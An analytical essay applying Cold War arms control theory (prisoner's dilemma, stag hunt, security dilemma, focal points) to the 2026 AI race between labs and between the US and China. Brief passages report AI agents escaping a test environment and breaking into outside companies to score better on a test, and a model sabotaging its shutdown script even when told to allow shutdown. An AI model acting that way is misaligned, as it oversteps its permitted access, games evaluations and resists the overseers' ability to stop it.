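# Cold War arms control theory and the management of the AI race

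## Races between rivals and the AI race of 2026

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for, whether or not they give up any weapons. Most of its theory dates from around 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and had little reason to believe each other's promises. A few American scholars, including the economist Thomas Schelling, the political scientist Morton Halperin and the psychologist Charles Osgood, tried to work out how such rivals could limit a competition that endangered both. In 2026, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments of the United States and China face a problem that looks similar, though how similar is debatable.

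### Why both sides may race

Two sides can end up racing even though both would prefer not to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations. Suppose two rivals must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. Racing might mean building more warheads, or training a stronger AI model with less testing. The numbers below show how much one side values each outcome. The rival's values are the same with the roles reversed.

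| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is therefore better however likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, the expected payoff is 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, for racing and only 3*p* for restraint. Both sides race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Some AI safety writers call this sort of trap "Moloch".

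The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to states. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Any one of them can run off after a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and then the others go hungry. Here nobody wants to cheat a faithful partner, because mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side and racing against a restrained rival is worth 3. But a hunter who suspects that the others will leave does better to leave first. If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint is now worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than one half. Two rivals who each put the chance of the other's restraint at 40 percent will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right.

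The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. If being exploited is a disaster worth −2 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when *p* exceeds three quarters. If it is a survivable loss worth 0.5, *p* need only exceed one third. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of arms competition, and his example was the American quarrel over the hydrogen bomb. The two sides disagreed less about Soviet intentions than about the consequences of misjudging them. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, while its advocates believed that a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

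Which measures help depends on which game the parties are in. In a stag hunt, anything that makes restraint more believable, such as a telephone line, an observer at an exercise or a visible pause, can tip both sides over the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, such measures are useless by themselves, or worse, because the advantage of racing is 1 + *p*, which grows as the rival becomes more trustworthy. Changing the payoffs does help, for example through inspections that catch a cheat too early for cheating to be worth 5. Repetition also helps. Suppose each side would answer one betrayal by racing ever after, and each round has a chance *q* of being followed by another. Steady restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *q*) and betrayal 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*), so restraint is the better choice once *q* reaches one half. Repetition can't help in a race whose winner gains a permanent lead, because there are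 no later rounds.

According to Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, Schelling began by assuming that both superpowers wanted peaceful coexistence, but concluded that the prisoner's dilemma was the more accurate model because the stakes were so high and each side was so unsure of the other's intentions. Amadae thinks this choice did lasting harm, because it made the wish to exploit a peaceful rival look normal and so prepared the way for the American doctrine of 1980, which called for the ability to fight and prevail in a long nuclear war. That is a large effect to attribute to the choice of a model, and Amadae also reports a rival account in which President Carter's advisers simply changed their minds about Soviet power. Still, an analyst who plans for the worst about a rival's motives has assumed a prisoner's dilemma before looking at any evidence.

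The same argument has started again over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build it is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept two premises of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. From these they draw three conclusions against racing. A rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever did control it would gain more power at home than a democracy could easily check. On this view, a state does worse by racing while its rival holds back than it does when both hold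 back, and this preference distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

The case for restraint depends on whether governments believe that AI could escape human control. A government that dismisses this as science fiction still faces a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this with two states that each either pause or race. It sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and lets the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence rise above that. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. When the two states are nearly level and expect a catastrophe to do little harm, both race. When they expect very great harm, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these extremes, there is one range in which each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same, and another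 in which the leading state pauses while the lagging one races to catch up. The greater the advantage of winning, the greater the harm must be before a pause becomes rational. The outcome in this model depends above all on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be, and they can revise that belief without a new agreement.

### The security dilemma

Unlike hunters at their posts, states frighten one another even when they mean no harm. Jervis defined the security dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. Even if British ministers sincerely denied any hostile intent, the danger to other states would be the same.

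AI lends itself to this kind of misreading. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" (the year the Soviet Union fell). A planner in Beijing or Moscow has good reason to read this as a threat, even if an American reader takes it as a plan for protecting democracy.

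AI progress is also hard for outsiders to measure. In the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps observes that this progress sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters, where there is nothing like a missile silo to photograph, so states assume the worst. She concludes that a fast and fairly open advance would be safer than a long, opaque one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because it rewards whoever skimps on safety. Brundage has the stronger argument on openness, because Kreps's case needs a moderate level of it, and a hard race gives every participant a motive to withhold it.

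### Who is racing in late 2026

There are two AI races, one inside the other. The inner race is between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American firms against a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Brundage's chapter in the RAND volume names the three leaders as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and notes that the safety policies of all three let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. He also gives evidence that competition has already reduced the time for testing. Around 2023 companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, whereas by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. He concedes that better procedures explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, fewer models would be released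 with flaws that the developer knew of or could easily have found.

AI companies fear that any company that slows down alone will lose customers and influence to the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* presents this as the classic prisoner's dilemma. The facts it reports fit a stag hunt just as well, because a company that would gladly slow down with the others, but not alone, may have the payoffs of either game.

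The outer race is between the United States and China. Western estimates usually put American models about six months ahead, according to Volz and Metz (2026) in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. The economist Baker (2026) gave the same figure in December in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Competition?* The state newspaper China Daily put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). According to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap could widen to as much as nine months under American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

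A House Republican told a hearing that the United States was in "an arms race with China", and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the remark as typical of both parties. There is also a commercial worry, because Chinese models often cost less than a tenth as much as American ones, as Baker notes. Most are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no single company or government can control them once they are released.

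The evidence about China's aims is thinner, because its leaders deliberate in private. Xi Jinping told a study session in 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and China has an obvious interest in not depending on chips that Washington can withhold. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that, at least in public, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, describing the actual race to human-level AI as one among mostly American companies.

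Volz and Metz, by contrast, describe two governments that both regard AI as decisive for military, technological and economic strength. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a country can compete hard for chips, customers and military uses without rushing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues worry that cooperation may fail as it does in a stag hunt, with China starting to rush because Americans keep saying that it already has.

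### The employees' statement of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, people in the inner race said publicly that they wanted a way to slow it. Axios reports that several disclosures had shaken them. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a test.

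*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared a week later. By one early count, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed the statement, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

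The signatories of the open letter asked for the means to coordinate later, not for a slowdown. The blogger thezvi stresses this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and thinks the restrained wording is why so many people signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, found the letter too soft for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and by September heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

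John Schulman, one of the signers, valued the statement for creating common knowledge. Each company now knows that people at the others share its worry, and knows that they know it. In a stag hunt, this helps because it raises everyone's estimate of *p*. But signing requires little of the signer. By a rough count that thezvi reproduces, the signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of the staff at Google's AI division. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

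### Cold War arms control, 1958–1991

The American and Soviet governments had three decades of practice at this kind of problem. These are the main events.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Experts from East and West meet in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union have stopped testing without a treaty. |
| 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing, and the United States follows. Schelling and Halperin publish *Strategy and Arms Control*. |
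| 1962 | Osgood publishes *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. The Cuban missile crisis breaks out in October. |
| 1963 | President Kennedy halts American tests in the atmosphere. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. The Partial Test Ban Treaty outlaws all but underground tests. |
| 1968 | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. |
| 1969 | President Nixon renounces biological weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) begin. |
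| 1972 | The superpowers sign SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature, with no provision for inspections. |
| 1975 | In the Helsinki Final Act, 35 states agree to give notice of large military manoeuvres. |
| 1979 | The superpowers sign SALT II, which the US Senate never approves. Soviet troops enter Afghanistan. |
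| 1983 | Able Archer, a NATO exercise, alarms parts of the Soviet military. |
| 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev stops Soviet nuclear tests. The United States goes on testing, and the Soviet Union resumes in 1987. |
| 1986 | The Stockholm Document gives European states a right to inspect one another's manoeuvres. |
| 1987 | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolishes a whole class of missiles, with inspectors on site. |
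| 1988 | Gorbachev announces a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. |
| 1990 | The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limits tanks, artillery and aircraft. |
| 1991 | The superpowers sign the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements. The Soviet Union dissolves in December. |

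## What Schelling and Halperin meant by arms control

In the summer of 1960, scholars from Harvard and MIT met to look for ways to control the nuclear competition without abolishing the weapons. Official diplomacy had stalled. Washington and Moscow each proposed complete disarmament in steps arranged so that the other would refuse, Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). Halperin badgered Schelling about the need for a primer on the whole subject until Schelling agreed to write one with him. *Strategy and Arms Control* appeared in 1961, and members of the new Kennedy administration had it within weeks of the inauguration, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling's ideas.

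### Arms control without disarmament

For Schelling and Halperin, arms control was cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that this was a bold claim because it found a common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. Even hardened cold warriors already accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin also held that arms control and sound military strategy should have much the same goals.

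Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, already contains much of the theory. Schelling wrote that Americans and Russians would both gain if striking first brought less advantage, if false alarms and panic became rarer, and if no third party could drag them into war. Both could also save money on efforts that cancelled each other out. None of this depended on trust, and Schelling even suspected that rivals would struggle to reach an understanding unless both admitted how little they trusted each other. He thought ancient despots had reached such understandings by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass.

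Many people thought it odd that arms control should aim to limit a war that had already begun. Schelling asked his readers to imagine that Moscow wanted to surrender halfway through a nuclear war. Washington would need a way to check that the offer was not a trick, and a one-hour pause might decide the outcome. Neither government had prepared the procedures or equipment for such a check.

Supporters of disarmament measured progress by reductions in weapons, with zero as the goal. Schelling left open whether rivals should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms, different arms, or new rules for the arms they had. He accepted that the result might cost more money. He also doubted that a nearly disarmed world would be calm, because a cheater gains more when everyone has few weapons. Twenty hidden missiles hardly matter if each side has a thousand, but they could be decisive if each side has none.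 He also concluded that weapons able to destroy only cities can be safer than weapons able to destroy other weapons, because each side's population then serves as a hostage and neither side has much to gain by shooting first.

Treaties were only one means of arms control. When Schelling wrote, the superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without a signed agreement or any right of inspection. Each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too, and Schelling regarded this expectation as the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, written or not. He saw the same logic in the lines that patrolling bombers did not cross and in the care both governments took to keep American and Soviet troops from fighting directly. Because such tacit bargains rely on behaviour, each side must be able to see what the other is doing, guess why, and work out what would count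 as an answer. Schelling therefore expected simple and conspicuous limits (focal points) to last longest.

Schelling acknowledged that nobody can tell whether a limit is good or bad without a good deal of analysis, and that new technology can soon overturn the analysis. A satellite built to warn of an attack may later help an attacker choose targets. He also thought that small measures were likely to favour one side, and that larger packages did better because the biases of their parts would tend to cancel out.

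### Why the kind of weapon matters more than the number

The goal of arms control was strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms race stability).

Suppose each side has 100 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying the missile in the silo it targets. An attacker who fires all 100 destroys 70 on average, which leaves the victim with 30 missiles and the attacker with none. A smaller attack also leaves the attacker with fewer missiles than the victim, because each missile fired destroys only 0.7 enemy missiles on average.

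If every missile instead carries five warheads, 40 missiles carry 200, enough to aim two at every silo. A missile survives both with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so the victim has about 9 missiles left, while the attacker still has 60 in reserve.

| Forces on each side | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles, one warhead each | 100 | 30 | 0 |
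| 100 missiles, five warheads each | 40 | 9 | 60 |
| 50 missiles, five warheads each | 20 | 4.5 | 30 |

A missile with *m* warheads, each of which destroys its target with probability *k*, can destroy up to *mk* enemy missiles on average. Attacking improves the balance when *mk* is greater than 1. This is impossible with a single warhead, however accurate, but with two warheads *mk* is already 1.4 at *k* = 0.7.

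Halving both arsenals, as in the last row, doesn't change the attacker's relative advantage and leaves the victim with fewer missiles for retaliation. Adding weapons can do more good. If each side has 100 five-warhead missiles and adds 20 more on submarines that the enemy can't find, the same attack leaves the victim with 29 missiles instead of 9. A limit on dangerous weapons may therefore go together with an increase in safer ones.

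A political leader might count cities instead of the missiles in this example, since nine surviving missiles could still deliver 45 warheads. Jervis argues that first-strike advantages hardly matter as long as both governments expect devastation whoever starts the war. They begin to matter when leaders compare surviving warheads and already think that war is close. Each side then has to worry about the other's fear as well as its own, because a government that expects to lose its retaliatory force may strike first or launch on a warning alone. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* makes the same point, that mutual fear could turn a crisis into a catastrophe.

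Jervis also found that the usual reasoning compares striking first with striking second but leaves out how well a state expects to do if peace lasts. Let *V* be the value of continued peace, *F* the value of striking first, *S* the value of suffering the first blow, and *w* the chance that the rival will attack. Striking first is the better choice when *w* is greater than (*V* − *F*)/(*V* − *S*). With *V* = 0, *F* = −80 and *S* = −100, a state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 percent likely. If it expects peace to bring steady decline, so that *V* is −60, the threshold drops to 50 percent. If *V* falls below −80, the state attacks even if it is sure that the rival would not. Strategists call this preventive war, as opposed to pre-emption, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. Jervis thought that the arms controllers had paid too little attention to preventive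 war.

Arms race stability depends heavily on information. Schelling imagined two sides that each feel safe as long as the enemy has no more than twice as many missiles as they do. If both know the true numbers, they can stop at a modest level. But suppose each side is so unsure of the enemy's number that it must plan for four times the true figure. A side facing 100 missiles then plans for 400 and builds 200. Its rival, facing 200, plans for 800 and builds 400, and so on without end. Better information could stop this race even if neither side's intentions improved.

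A stable nuclear balance may encourage smaller wars, because either side may feel freer to start one if neither can credibly threaten all-out war. Schelling and Halperin saw this problem, later called the stability-instability paradox, and thought it could be reasonable to accept in exchange for a lower risk of total war.

### Could a lead in AI become irreversible?

The closest equivalent in AI to a first-strike advantage is a lead that the rival could never make up. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His evidence is Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws became public in April. He also notes that in May Anthropic advised American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. The company expected stricter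 controls to give America about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

So far, leads between models have been short. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson thought in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have done so. A lead of that length could still become permanent if the leader used it to disable the other side's computers or weapons, or if its AI sped up AI research so much that the gap kept widening. Being ahead does not make either outcome inevitable. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. Ferguson finds that restraint striking and does not expect it from the present American leadership.

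Beijing's beliefs may matter more for stability than the facts. If Chinese leaders expect a permanent American lead, *V* is very low for them, and a preventive move can look rational even if they foresee no American attack. Ferguson thinks the most likely move would be against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties there and leave Washington to decide whether to fight over it. Ferguson infers China's fear of a permanent American lead more than he documents it. His main Chinese source is an article in which the head of state security calls for research on the risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. A government that was not considering pre-emption could call for the same things.

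*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by former Google head Eric Schmidt and others, tries to build a stable order on this temptation to sabotage. It calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes it, any state that makes a large bid for sole control of advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. States that expect this have little reason to make such a bid.

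Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to punish an attack, and this works best when its retaliatory weapons are hard to destroy. Under MAIM, a rival threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds, so the project has to remain easy to damage. This gives the leader a reason to bury, disperse or hide its data centres, and the rival a reason to act before the leader finishes. The rival must also judge how close the project is to success, although outsiders can barely measure AI progress.

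MAIM is therefore mainly a form of deterrence. In deterrence, a state threatens to make a rival suffer if it takes a forbidden step, and it needs no cooperation from the rival. In arms control, a state promises restraint if its rival shows restraint too. Jervis notes that both depend on credibility, since a threat or a promise works only if the other side believes it. But deterrence fails when a state looks too weak, while arms control fails when a state looks too dangerous. MAIM's supporting rules do count as arms control in the 1961 sense. They include clear thresholds of escalation, some openness about data centres, and building data centres away from where civilians live, all of which make it less likely that a threat ends in an attack nobody wanted.

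In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memorandum in which Schelling proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten the Soviet leadership, not to win battles. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds this hard to reconcile with his book with Halperin on preventing accidental war. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, asked what would happen after the first demonstration. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. MAIM faces a similar question about escalation, because the victim of sabotage also has cyberweapons and knows where the other side's data centres are.

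### The case for a bargain

Supporters of negotiation over AI argue much as Schelling did about missiles. If a danger threatens both sides, each prefers mutual restraint to a race, and each can deter the other from cheating, then there is a bargain that both would keep because it serves their own interests. Each of these premises needs its own evidence.

The shared danger is the easiest to defend, and it does not require a belief in runaway superintelligence. Ferguson worries that criminals and terrorists could use a capable model to design a disease or attack a national payments system, and he proposes that America and China use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models like Mythos from spreading. The Cold War superpowers set a good precedent when they found a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, even though they threatened each other with annihilation. *What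 History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes how China's first nuclear test in 1964 alarmed both superpowers because it showed that a very poor country could build the bomb. They disagreed for years over West Germany's place in NATO's nuclear plans, then compromised in 1966 after signs that India might build the bomb next. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

The second premise, that both sides prefer mutual restraint, is harder to establish. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that the United States had a national strategy of "global AI dominance", which suggests that it was not looking for a partner in restraint. A rule against the spread of powerful models would also hurt China, because its companies could no longer release such models with open weights. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model in January 2025, Nvidia, the American chipmaker,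 lost about $589 billion of its market value in a day. A rule that stopped such releases but let American companies keep selling access to their own models would be lopsided, as Schelling expected small measures to be. Ferguson also wants the American companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Together the two limits would hurt both sides, so they are more plausible as a package than either is alone.

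The expectation that the other side would respond in kind was probably enough to deter secret nuclear tests, but it would not deter cheating on an AI agreement if a few months of secret training could bring a decisive lead. The third premise therefore depends on how reversible a lead is and how well inspectors can tell permitted from forbidden software work. If a lead is hard to reverse and inspectors can't reliably tell the difference, even a government convinced of the common interest could refuse to sign.

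### What the critics say

Some of the harshest criticism of arms control came from Schelling himself. In an essay in the winter of 1985–86, he complained that negotiators had stopped asking which weapons were dangerous and were obsessed with how many each side had. Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes his verdict that the talks on offensive weapons had been "mostly mindless, without a guiding philosophy". He thought arms control had both peaked and ended with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept both countries open to retaliation by banning nationwide missile defences. According to *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, conservatives blamed arms control for failing to stop the Soviet build-up, while liberals blamed it for failing to stop the arms race.

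The missile example shows what Schelling meant. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers, but a side can keep its launchers constant and still move from the first row of the table to the second. Cameron lists warheads, accuracy and speed of delivery among the things the negotiators neglected. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes the race in quality that followed, which produced missiles such as the American MX and Trident D-5. It also raises a problem for Schelling's standard. The Soviet SS-20 was mobile and hard to destroy, as a stabilising missile should be, but its deployment set off one of the worst crises of the late Cold War.

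Schelling was criticizing how arms control was practiced, and his theory could still hold even if he was right. His timing was also unlucky, because less than two years later Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles. An AI agreement could still count the wrong thing. If it capped the number of chips but ignored what developers could do with each chip, it would repeat the mistake of 1972.

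Some critics attack the theory itself, arguing that politics causes wars and weapons are only the means of fighting them. They think arms control is possible only when it is unnecessary, because enemies who might fight won't agree to anything that matters, and countries on good terms don't care about each other's missiles. The strategist Colin Gray made a version of this case in *House of Cards*. Jervis, who was far more sympathetic to arms control, conceded much of it. The major agreements came when Gorbachev was changing the Soviet Union from within, and Jervis could find hardly any wars that both sides would have called off immediately after they began. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds that Schelling's generation misread 1914 and Pearl Harbor, treating wars that grew out of political decisions as accidents of military technology.

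This is a serious objection to the claim that arms control by itself brings peace, but it does less to weaken the claim that enemies can reduce a particular risk. The superpowers were still enemies when they agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Cameron's account of that treaty suggests how politics and arms control can work together. The test ban made it harder to build a West German bomb, which the Soviet Union feared above all, and it came with an unwritten understanding that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. Accidents were also a real danger, even if they had not caused earlier wars. During the missile crisis, a local Soviet officer had an American spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. This reply is stronger for AI, because a system that escapes its developers' control could do great harm without any political quarrel.

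Cameron's history also supports a more cynical reading, in which states use arms control to gain advantage. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the Senate that the test ban could increase America's nuclear lead, because Americans were better at the underground tests it still allowed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped both superpowers preserve their dominance, as their allies recognised. France and China stayed out for decades, and India refused to sign. Yet a treaty that benefits one side more can still benefit both, and McNamara's argument probably made the test ban easier for sceptical senators to accept. The cynical reading is most useful for predicting who will object to an agreement. India and France would see a Sino-American agreement to keep powerful AI from everyone else much as they saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

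Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, combine most of these objections and add some that are specific to AI. They argue that Chinese and American aims are fundamentally opposed, and that China wants an agreement because it is behind and intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would see to it that Chinese companies ignored it. As precedents they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record in the Cold War. They add that AI is not a class of weapons that inspectors can count. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing visible changes in between. They would have the United States deny China chips, software and expertise, and move as fast as possible itself. (They disclose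 that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part on the state of AI, which contains the argument about counting.)

Their point about unequal enforcement is strong. A democracy with a free press and independent courts would find it harder to cheat through a secret programme than a one-party state would, and any agreement would have to make up for this through inspection. Their precedents are weaker. The victors imposed the Versailles limits on Germany, which had no interest of its own in keeping them, so the case is little help in judging bargains between equals. Krepon judges that the list of Soviet violations that hawks compiled in the 1980s was partly true but mostly exaggerated.

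The argument about counting is sound against a treaty that caps AI models the way SALT I capped missile launchers. But it does not address most of what Schelling and Halperin meant by arms control, which included notice, exchanges of information and rules of conduct. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is to keep chips from China, because chips and the machines that make them are scarce, physical and mostly in Western or allied hands. But those same features would also help inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg report that smugglers and cloud services already get around the American controls, which is a problem both for inspection and for keeping chips from China.

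They also don't explain how a faster race would deal with the danger they describe. They cite tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI systems are developing something like "a mind of their own". Their recommendation to go as quickly as possible is odd after this, unless one is confident that the leader can solve the problem on the way.

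Ferguson starts from much the same facts about power but reaches the opposite policy. He agrees that China is behind, and thinks this is why Beijing should want to negotiate now, while it is vulnerable to American action. He calls for a détente, a deliberate easing of tension, that would bring AI into an arms control agreement. He thinks the United States needs détente too, because its government has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024 and the war with Iran has used up munitions that will take many months to replace. If he is right about Chinese fears, each new restriction under Dodge and Hochberg's policy of denial makes the future look worse to Beijing and a preventive move more likely. Dodge and Hochberg do not consider this danger.

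The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in the 1960s, and, as he says, it was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. This weakens his argument on one point, because a Chinese government that expects to catch up within a year or two has the same reason to wait. American negotiators would have to offer it something better than waiting, such as access to chips, but that is the advantage Anthropic and the White House want to keep.

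## Focal points and where to draw a limit

Two governments that both want a limit still have to settle on the same one. They can negotiate it if they can talk freely, but if they can't, or if neither believes what the other signs, each has to guess which limit the other will keep to. Schelling (1980) worked out how people make such guesses in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. They look for a focal point, an option that stands out, so that each side expects the other to expect it.

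### What makes a point focal

Schelling's example was a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go. Her prediction depends on his, so more reasoning doesn't settle the question. They will probably meet if one place seems obvious to both and each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

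Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When he asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two random members of that group would match 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two people who tossed coins. Most of those who had to meet a stranger in New York chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time. In another puzzle, everyone would win whatever sum they named if they all named the same one. Of 41 people, 12 wrote $1,000,000, and only three wrote a number that wasn't a power of ten.

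An option is also more likely to become a focal point if it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one. What stands out also depends on who is choosing and when. Many of Schelling's respondents were New England students in the 1950s, who met their dates at Grand Central because all the trains went there. Schelling told the Richmond Fed that when he asked later students the same question, they almost never chose Grand Central.

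A focal point need not be the best option. Two parachutists who land close together without radios may both walk to a distant house, the only landmark on their maps, instead of meeting halfway. It need not be fair either. In one version of the puzzle, A knew where B had landed but B had no idea where A was. Nearly everyone in A's position walked the whole way, while most of those in B's position waited. A focal point also differs from a norm, a rule that people feel they ought to obey and blame others for breaking. The parachutists walk to the house only because each expects to find the other there, not out of duty. In practice, focal points and norms are hard to separate. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, think it unclear whether conventions grow out of focal points or the other way round.

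Focal points help rivals choose among limits that both would keep, but in a prisoner's dilemma even the most obvious limit does not remove the temptation to race.

### Differences of kind and differences of degree

Schelling later used the idea to explain why some wars stay limited. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints passages on this from his book *Arms and Influence*. Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. A 1925 protocol had outlawed it, but Schelling thought only the fear of retaliation in kind enforced the ban. In Korea, the United States used no nuclear weapons and did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, while its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan.

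An enemy can recognise a rule of "no gas" without explanation. An enemy who can only watch cannot tell whether an army is limiting gas to use against soldiers, in defence or after a warning, though some of these rules might be more sensible than a total ban. A failed first attempt to set a limit may also spoil the chance of any limit at all. Nuclear weapons present the same difficulty. If a government used one on a bridge over the Yalu, a second target would look almost as good as the first, and nobody could explain why ten weapons were acceptable but eleven were not.

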